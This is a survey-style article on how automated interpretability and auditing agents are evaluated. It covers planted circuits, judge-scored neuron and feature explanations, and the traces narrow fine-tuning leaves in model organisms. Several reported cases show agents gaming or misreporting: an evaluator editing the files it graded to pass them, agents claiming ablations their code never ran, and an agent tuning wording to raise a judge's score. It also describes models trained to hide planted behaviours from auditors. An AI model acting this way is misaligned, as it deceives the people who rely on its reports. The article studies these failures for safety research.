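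Ten components from one circuit are a small sample, and the graders differed. Counting the lower of two grades probably reduced the planted scores, which could explain some of the apparent improvement by Claude and GPT-5.4 but not Gemini's sharp drop. The Llama circuit includes components that look important through the logit lens but have little effect when an experimenter intervenes on them. Gemini often took such signals as proof of a causal role. Khan and colleagues list these components, along with redundant heads, among the difficulties that their planted benchmark lacks.

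On the 17 planted-circuit components that people checked, the three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's tests often missed part of the hypothesis, although its code nearly always ran. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but that alone would not lead them to design better tests.

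Agents could also score well with little testing. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4's description score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.53. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network for only 15 of the 31 circuits. For 12 it only observed the network, and for the other four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

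### Grading the research as well as the answer

Scoring only the final answer gives those four cases full credit. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which instead inspects how an interpretability project reached its conclusions. It checks whether the plan, code and report agree. It reruns the experiments without seeing the report, and another agent compares the new results with the originals. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. These checks don't require a known answer, so they work on networks that nobody designed.

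Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten addressing open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. In an agent's replication of the indirect-object study, the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was recalling the published conclusion.

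A judge that compared an agent's final explanation with a published one would have missed other failures. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations although their code contained none. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) describes a "validation" that only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list.

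Human reviewers found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and it agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checks. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could not run the code. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so the figures are weak evidence of how often outside experts would agree. MechEvalAgent also had more chances to find failures, because it ran three times and a check counted as failed if any run failed it.

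Sound research can still produce a wrong explanation, or one of several that fit the evidence, so these checks can only supplement a test of the explanation itself. The evaluator also needs monitoring. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was grading to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

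## Scoring explanations of real neurons and features by prediction

Most components of real networks have no published description to compare an agent's answer with, and the swap test checks only how an agent groups attention heads. Without ground truth, researchers usually judge an explanation by whether a reader can use it to predict when the component will activate. The generated-image check on MAIA was one version of this test. For language models, the reader is usually a second language model, which makes it practical to score thousands of explanations.

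### OpenAI's puzzles and GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using both planted and real targets. The planted targets were 19 neuron puzzles, each made up of sentences with invented activations, the explanation those activations follow, and some false explanations. They also worked with all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which have no known correct explanations to check against.

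For the real neurons, Bills and colleagues used a simulation score. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts, from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average weighted by the simulator's probabilities, so 70% on 8 and 30% on 6 gives 7.4. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect explanation and about 0 for one that doesn't help.

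By this measure, most of the explanations were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, gives an average score of 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that explanations captured more than half of the variation in activations for 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total. OpenAI's summary of the work reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and calls most of them "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

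A low score on a real neuron may mean that GPT-4 missed a good explanation or that the neuron is too polysemantic to have a short one. Puzzles are designed to have a short explanation, so an explainer that fails to find it has made a mistake.

Later, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using OpenAI's puzzles as worked examples in some prompts. Their automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on a simulation score, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones. The automated method had an advantage because it wrote 25 candidates for each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. Still, the score can separate a right description from plainly wrong ones. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", the correct candidate scored 0.86 and four others scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

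### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper scores for SAE features. In detection, a language model judge reads the explanation and a set of texts, then picks the texts it expects to activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its method, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

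In an invented example of detection scoring, a feature activates on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The judge sees 20 sentences, ten of which activate the feature. Eight of those ten contain "so far", one contains "thus far" and one contains "to date". The detection score is the share of the 20 sentences that the judge classifies correctly, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Explanation | Activating sentences picked | Other sentences picked | Correct answers | Detection score |
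|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So far" | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 18 | 90% |
| "So far", "thus far" or "to date", applied correctly | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20 | 100% |
| The same explanation, applied badly | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 | 60% |
| Any phrase about the time up to now | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20 | 100% |

The first explanation is incomplete but loses only 10 points, because the phrases it omits are rare. The second loses 40 points if the judge applies it badly. The last is too broad, since it also covers "until now" and "recently". It still gets full marks because none of the other ten sentences contains such a phrase.

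### An agent that matched a simpler method

In a 2026 post, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether an agent's experiments lead to better explanations of SAE features. Their baseline was Delphi, EleutherAI's standard tool, which shows a language model some examples that activate a feature and asks it once for the pattern. They first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about the model's output. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were hard to read, and one of these was an 89-word list for a pattern that can be described in 14 words.

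They then built an agent with tools aimed at these failures. It could sample weak activations as well as strong ones, see which words a feature makes more likely, and steer the model with the feature. It could also score its own draft explanations as it worked and write texts to test a hypothesis. For example, one feature seemed to respond to "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature responded to recorded evidence instead.

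Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent, Delphi and human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The human researchers used Neuronpedia, a website where they could explore features, test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the automated explanations and judged all of them. The comparison included detection, fuzzing and an embedding score, which measures whether activating texts are closer in meaning to the explanation than other texts are.

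| Source of explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Delphi, one-shot | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature and scored no better than a single request to the same model. The agent's explanations were clearly better on some features that Delphi had got wrong. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

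### Better explanations with lower scores

The human researchers wrote their explanations to be brief, cover most of a feature's activations, account for edge cases, set clear boundaries and state any effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better than the automated ones by these criteria, but the judge scored the human ones much lower.

Three features show how this happened. For feature 1, the human explanation listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. It scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For feature 11, the researcher wrote that the feature predicts a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. For feature 7, the human explanation was about grammatical words used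 in nonstandard ways. It did well in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the judge must have applied the explanation more or less backwards, unless the explanation itself was wrong.

The agent gradually shifted towards whatever raised its score. In one run on feature 7, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without running another experiment. It seldom used steering, which could have revealed features related to output, because the results didn't raise its score. Sometimes it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. Finally, they wrote a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept whichever scored highest, and it outscored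 both Delphi and the agent.

Planted tests can also reward the wrong habits, but their designers know the correct answer and can compare a high-scoring answer with it. Here, the only evidence that the agent was getting worse came from people reading its explanations.

### Whether the features or the scorer set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne take their results as weak evidence that the quality of SAE features limits the score. Many features are polysemantic or split a concept awkwardly, so no short explanation would predict them well. In support, they show that scores fall as a feature's activation spreads over more tokens. The table groups the 27 features by the share of total activation on the most common token.

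| Share on most common token | Features | Human | Agent | Delphi | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Some features are evidently harder than others. That would also explain why the agent's scores correlate with Delphi's at 0.81, which Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute to a similar style of explanation. But untidiness can't explain why the human explanations did so badly. If it were the cause, the gap should nearly vanish on the tidiest features, but people scored 19.5 points below Delphi on those and 16.7 points below it on the most diffuse ones.

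Feature 1 gives more direct evidence that the judge was the problem. The human explanation covers everything that Delphi's does, and "thus far" and "to date" are too rare to produce many false alarms. A judge who applied both explanations correctly would have given the human one about the same score as Delphi's or a higher one, so most of the 38-point gap must come from how the judge used it. The human explanations also came within two points of the automated ones on embedding scores, which fits this reading because that test doesn't involve a judge applying the explanation. The test is coarse, though, because an explanation on roughly the right subject can score well.

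The script scored above 84% on the same kind of test, so its success also counts against a cap near that level. Feature quality probably limits how well any explanation can do on the most diffuse features, while the judge accounts for much of the gap between people and machines. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the scorer penalises careful qualifications. They found that weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier than the strongest ones, and that explanations covering them are harder for a judge to apply.

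Rescoring the same 81 explanations with a stronger judge, or with people, would help settle the question. If the scores of the human explanations rose much more than the others, the problem would lie mainly with the original judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The sample would still be small, with 27 features from one layer of one model.

### Errors that the test texts don't reveal

High scores can also be misleading. The 300 GPT-2 XL explanations mentioned earlier all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, yet their precision averaged only 0.64. Huang and colleagues, who drew them from the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored that high, point out that the texts used for scoring rarely include the cases in which an explanation fails.

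Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong. The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score.

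To catch such errors, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a test sentence. A neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between the simulation score and F1, a combination of precision and recall, was −0.1, so a higher simulation score was no sign of a better explanation. All 300 scores were at least 0.8, and such a narrow range tends to hide a correlation, so this result doesn't show that simulation scores are useless in general.

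Oikarinen and colleagues built their two sanity checks around this kind of failure. One check makes a correct description too narrow by randomly removing half of its labels, and the other makes it too broad by adding labels where the concept is absent. Only five of the 18 metrics, including correlation and F1, passed both checks. Recall failed, which is a problem for crowdsourced evaluations that show people only a neuron's strongest activations. Correlation also failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random examples, which Bills and colleagues used for their scores.

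The same weakness affects detection if the non-activating texts are a random sample. In this invented example, a feature activates on 100 of 10,000 sentences. The judge is given 50 activating sentences and 50 non-activating ones, and applies every explanation perfectly.

| Explanation | Sentences that fit | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall | Expected detection score | Correlation over all sentences |
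|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Too broad | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.5% | 0.70 |
| Too narrow | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.71 |

The broad and narrow explanations are about equally bad by correlation, but under detection scoring the narrow one loses 25 points and the broad one loses half a point. An agent that tries to maximise this score should choose the broader of two explanations whenever it is in doubt. Testers can reduce the problem by including near misses, such as sentences with "until now" for the feature that responds to "so far".

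### High scores on networks that have learned nothing

An explanation may be correct and score highly even if the feature it describes has nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain and judge them.

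In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were more clearly separated in smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's input numbers with new random ones every time the token appeared. Features from this control scored close to chance, so the judge was not giving everything a high score.

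Random networks can do well because a word produces recognisable activations even when the weights are random. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature that activates on one particular word, and naming that word explains the feature accurately. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activations over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract patterns. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not show the same rise.

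The explanations of the random networks' features may well be true, so their high scores are not necessarily errors. But the scores show that a high average for a model's features is weak evidence that an agent has discovered anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. These networks also provide a test with a known answer, because any claim that training gave them a mechanism must be false.

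### Predicting activations without explaining their effects

All these scores concern when a component activates, but a component matters to a network because of its effect on later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be causing later layers to capitalize the next word, or it could be counting sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would get the same score in either case.

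The same problem affects the seven output features among the 50 that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied. They estimate that about 15% of features are output features, and that all current automated methods explain them wrongly. The methods describe the words that come before the predicted token, and the scorer gives those descriptions high scores. This is how Delphi's explanation of feature 11 scored 30 points higher than the human one.

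Bills and colleagues did propose a test that involves the output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it in their notes for a university class. The experimenter replaces a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the model's output moves. The score is

1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation).

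If replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones changes the output by 0.04, and replacing them with their average changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.6. Because this scoring takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the explanation describes the neuron's effect, because predictions that match the real activations exactly leave the output unchanged, whatever the explanation omits.

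Huang and colleagues tested the effects more directly. If certain neurons represent years, copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, choosing neurons whose GPT-4 explanations mentioned the concept. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than the same number of random ones. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had much more effect, so the tests could detect neurons that mattered, and GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to identify them. They also found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, but this is weaker evidence against the explanations because other neurons may carry the same information.

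### Starting from the concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) reverses the usual task by giving agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and having them find the one SAE feature that best represents it. It has 20 tasks on two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with a dictionary of 131,072 features. An agent writes texts, sees which features they activate, compares candidates and submits one.

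The reference answer for each task is an "Expert" feature, which Tan and colleagues took from Neuronpedia's presets or selected themselves. They calculate three scores:

- **Rank** compares how prominently the two features activate on texts about the concept. It equals 100 × 2r(Expert) / (r(submitted) + r(Expert)), where r is a feature's average position when all features are ordered by activation. The Expert feature scores 100 by definition.
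- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including near misses such as English sentences about Portuguese. It is 100 for perfect separation and 0 for chance or worse.
- **Steering** measures how much of the concept appears in the model's answers when the evaluators steer it with the feature. GPT-4o rates the answers, and the score subtracts the better of two controls, no steering and steering in a random direction.

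| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feature | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |

The best agents came close to the Expert features at separating texts but did only about half as well at steering. Some agents designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for cats because it activated more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on a sentence about a cat, but in one Portuguese run it submitted a feature that had scored higher on the English translation of its own Portuguese text (4.50) than on the original (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that activated at 70.25 on a patient history without any symptoms,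 and dismissed this as negligible.

The Expert features are not ground truth, because nobody planted the concepts. Tan and colleagues also selected most of the Expert features using the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw. This selection partly explains the Expert's near-perfect Activation score.

Some submitted features are arguably better answers than the reference. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that steered the model slightly better than the Expert feature did (88.75 compared with 85.00). It also didn't activate on an English passage about the Portuguese language, where the Expert feature reached 33.67. But it responded weakly to Portuguese itself, with an average position of about 643 compared with 13 for the Expert feature. Its Rank score was therefore 3.97, and its overall score was 64.24, compared with 95.00 for the Expert feature. For real estate listings, two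 alternatives scored 90.0 and 94.4 on steering, while the Expert feature scored 39.4. However, one alternative made a third of the model's answers incoherent or badly repetitive, and the other did this to half of them.

Rank also strongly affects the order of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol is 8.5 points behind Kimi K3 overall, but only 1.5 points behind on the average of the other two scores.

The gap in steering is harder to explain by the choice of reference. The score depends on each feature's effect on the model, and Tan and colleagues tried several steering strengths for each alternative feature but used a fixed strength for the Expert feature. On the 13 tasks where every agent submitted an alternative at least once, those alternatives averaged between 10 and 20 points, so the ones that beat the Expert feature were exceptions.

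## Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Explaining a neuron or a circuit describes only part of a network, but developers also want to know about whole models, such as whether a model has a habit that nobody intended. The usual planted target for testing this is a model organism. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams of people investigated a model that exploited errors in how its answers were scored during training and concealed that it did so. Methods from the exercise later informed audits of production models. Anthropic has since tested agents in the same way, and in its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms, because it thought the lack of a standard testbed was holding back research on such agents.

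Testers usually make models for planted tests by narrow fine-tuning, which can itself reveal what was planted. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe how Slocum taught models false facts, hoping to use the models as test targets for audits. The models brought up the facts in conversations that were only loosely related to them, which made the test too easy. Two colleagues then applied the logit lens to the models' activations and found words about the false facts before anyone had asked a relevant question.

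In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed this observation into a method, tried it on 33 model organisms and gave the results to an agent.

### Reading the difference between two models

The method requires both the fine-tuned model and the original. Minder and colleagues run the two on the same 10,000 samples of web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample. For each position j, they calculate the average difference

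δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_ft,ⱼ(xᵢ) − h_orig,ⱼ(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a text, N is the number of texts, and h_ft and h_orig are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models.

Averaging across texts removes changes that depend on the text. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, fine-tuning changes the activations by (3, 1) on a text about football, (3, −2) on one about tax and (3, 1) on one about the weather. The average is (3, 0), which keeps only the change to the first number because that change is the same for every text.

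The researchers turn this average into words with the logit lens and a second tool, Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope gives the model a prompt of repeated words ("man → man", "hello → hello") that ends with a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄ and records the words the model predicts next. For a model trained on false baking tips, these included "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

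They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of δ̄ at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests. One request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained to love cats wrote about cat coffee, and one trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

The 33 models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and are of four types.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Training data |
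|---|---|---|
| Belief in a false fact | 20 | Invented documents that treat it as true |
| Harmful advice | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports |
| Love of cats | 1 | Number sequences that induce this preference |
| Keeping a secret word | 6 | Guessing games in which the model gives hints |

At the most revealing of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of behaviour. GPT-5 mini, which was told the planted behaviour, judged which words were related. Two other graders were stricter, but all three found many more relevant words from the difference between the two models' average activations than from either model's average activations alone. The cat model is the most surprising case, since "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" appeared although its training data consisted only of numbers.

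### An agent with the readings

Minder and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5 the words from both tools, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 requests, but no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a few questions to the fine-tuned and original models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A comparison agent received only ordinary answers but could send up to 50 questions. GPT-5 mini graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 means the agent identified the broad objective.

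The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before answering. The GPT-5 results come from five runs and the GPT-5 Chat results from one.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 with readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with readings | 5 | 97% | 60% |
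| GPT-5 Chat with readings | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat, prompting only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With the readings and five questions, GPT-5 identified the broad objective of 30 of the 33 models (91%). With 50 questions but no readings, it identified 39%. Much of its success without the readings came from the secret-word models, whose answers openly revealed that they had been trained for a guessing game.

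However, a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a false-fact model, the rough topic is enough, so "business strategy" would earn a 2 for a model trained on false claims about productivity at Mercedes. The baking model has seven planted claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F and that butter should come straight from the freezer, and stating one of them exactly earns a 4. GPT-5 reached a 4 for only 30% of models, so the readings usually revealed the subject of the training without the details that an auditor would need. Minder and colleagues say the readings make an agent over 30 times better at identifying details, but that ratio is relative to a rate of 1%. For GPT-5 Chat, the ratio is 10.

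The readings also made the choice of agent almost irrelevant. When the agents could only ask questions, GPT-5 identified the objective about three times as often as GPT-5 Chat. With the readings, GPT-5 Chat scored slightly higher, though this could be chance because there was only a single run. In a statistical analysis of the grades, access to the readings had the largest effect, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ reliably. A benchmark of narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent investigates. Current agents would probably do better than GPT-5 did by asking questions, but a weak agent could still read the trace.

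### Broader training leaves little trace

If every kind of fine-tuning left such a trace, looking for traces would be a good way to find naturally occurring behaviours too. Minder and colleagues compared three models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after ordinary chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found no clear trace. One Qwen model produced seven apparently relevant words at a single position, but these were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition", and without the training data the researchers couldn't tell whether they meant anything.

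This comparison is imperfect because chat tuning covers thousands of subjects, so a grader has no single subject like "cake" to recognise. The grader also had only a generic description of chat tuning, and the researchers used a public dataset in place of the companies' own. Chat tuning may leave a constant mark that nobody would know how to name. But an agent could not easily read such a mark either, which is what matters for the test.

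Three models with more specialised training fall in between. Other researchers had started with a Qwen model that accepts images and adapted it to biomedical pictures, food or satellite images. Their training data was much more varied than a set of documents about one false fact. The trace almost disappeared from the Patchscope words and was faint in the steered text. An agent that had the readings and asked no questions still clearly beat one that asked 50 questions without them. When the agent with readings was allowed five questions, its advantage vanished. It often mentioned the right answer at first, then lost track of it while asking the models about pictures that it could describe only in words.

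Narrow training that comes last can also leave more prominent traces than the broad training before it. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat tuning, rather than with the chat model. The difference then included the effects of both stages, but the agent did about as well as before. An auditor could therefore still find a planted behaviour with only an early version of the model to compare against. A behaviour picked up during chat tuning would be one of many changes in the same difference, with nothing to make it stand out.

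### Overfitting to a shared theme

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing baking regardless of the input. Training doesn't penalise this, because it includes no documents on other subjects.

They tested the idea by removing the trace. At every token of a text, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

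h_new = P h_orig + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

P keeps the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. In the example above, δ̄ is (3, 0), so P keeps the first number. If the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2) and the original is (1, 3), the new activation is (1, 2).

The researchers then measured the change in loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on general text. The result on general text is the important one, because removing anything useful the model had learned would also worsen its predictions on the fine-tuning documents.

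Minder and colleagues ran the test on three false facts in each of three small models. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On general text, loss fell for Qwen and Llama, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma. Replacing activations along random directions did similar damage to Gemma but had almost no effect on the other two. The researchers think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the original that inserting any part of the original disrupted them. If so, the test on general text cannot show whether Gemma overfitted.

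Other results fit the explanation. Training a Qwen model on fewer documents made the trace fainter, though it also instilled the false facts less strongly. Most of the 33 models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but the trace is not a side effect of that method. It became slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three models by updating all their weights. Blocking the direction during training, by removing the five average differences from the activations at every step, reduced the trace only modestly.

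The causal test covered only false-fact models, whose training documents share an obvious subject. The cat model's number sequences have no visible subject, so its trace must come from something less visible that they share. Nobody has run the same test on the cat model.

### Mixing in unrelated text

If a shared theme causes the trace, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents about a false fact, mixed with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples, one for every ten documents, reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2, with or without the readings. With 80,000 samples, removing what remained of the trace hurt performance on the fine-tuning documents about half as much as it did without web text, even though the mixed models had trained for three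 times as many steps.

The drawback is that a model may learn the planted fact less well. The researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model judged whether a true or a false account was more likely. At the smallest ratio, Llama's trace fell to the level of the controls, but its belief in the false facts also fell. Qwen and Gemma lost much less belief, although some of the telltale words always remained in Qwen. Llama's trace may therefore have weakened partly because there was less planted behaviour to find.

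Mixing worked less well for the harmful-advice models. When the researchers added general conversations to the bad advice, the models misbehaved about as often as before, but some of the trace remained. Agents with the readings still did better than the best agent without them. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, though Szablewski and colleagues later found that mixing in an equal amount did not reliably make behaviours harder to read.

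### A high score without an investigation

An agent can do well on a narrowly trained model by detecting traces left by the training. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training may not leave such traces, because the examples that produced it were scattered among much other data. The 91% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same agent would identify a naturally occurring behaviour. The ranking of methods may not carry over either. On narrowly trained models, tools that compare activations do much better than questioning the model, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the training data became more varied.

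Cloud and Slocum give some reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning altogether. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and an auditor of such a model could use what the trace reveals. The later stages of training at AI companies are also much narrower than the first. And some dangerous tendencies, such as scheming against developers, might be active in a model even when it is doing something unrelated. If so, a natural behaviour could leave a trace as a planted one does. This is still a conjecture, whereas the chat-tuned models are at least some evidence that broad training leaves no trace so easy to read.

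Testers can check for the trace before they use a model to score agents. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, apply Patchscope to the average difference and measure the share of words related to the planted behaviour, which is zero for a model with no readable trace.

A result of zero on this check would not rule out other traces. *AuditBench* (2026) acknowledges that training methods can make a target easier or harder to audit. Its models were trained to resist revealing their behaviours when questioned, but that does not necessarily hide a behaviour from someone who can inspect the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original weights of these models from their fine-tuned weights and keeps only the dominant direction of each difference. This was enough to isolate planted behaviours, and it worked especially well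 on models trained on synthetic documents.

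## The same hidden behaviour planted in different ways

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is only one way to plant a behaviour. If a score measures how well an agent can find a certain behaviour, it should stay about the same when testers plant that behaviour another way. Two studies from 2026 let us check this. *AuditBench* tested agents on large models with worrying behaviours, and Szablewski and colleagues applied white-box tools to small models with harmless ones, under tighter controls. In both studies, the results depended heavily on how the testers planted the behaviour.

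### Four versions of each behaviour

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. One model flatters its users, another makes up citations about AI safety, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. AuditBench plants each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by two methods. It trains the transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. It trains the document models on 40,000 invented texts about tests in which a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 shows the behaviour.

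Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. A more capable model might hide its flaws, so the researchers trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Two planting methods and two strengths of training against confession give four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could chat freely with the target. In most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

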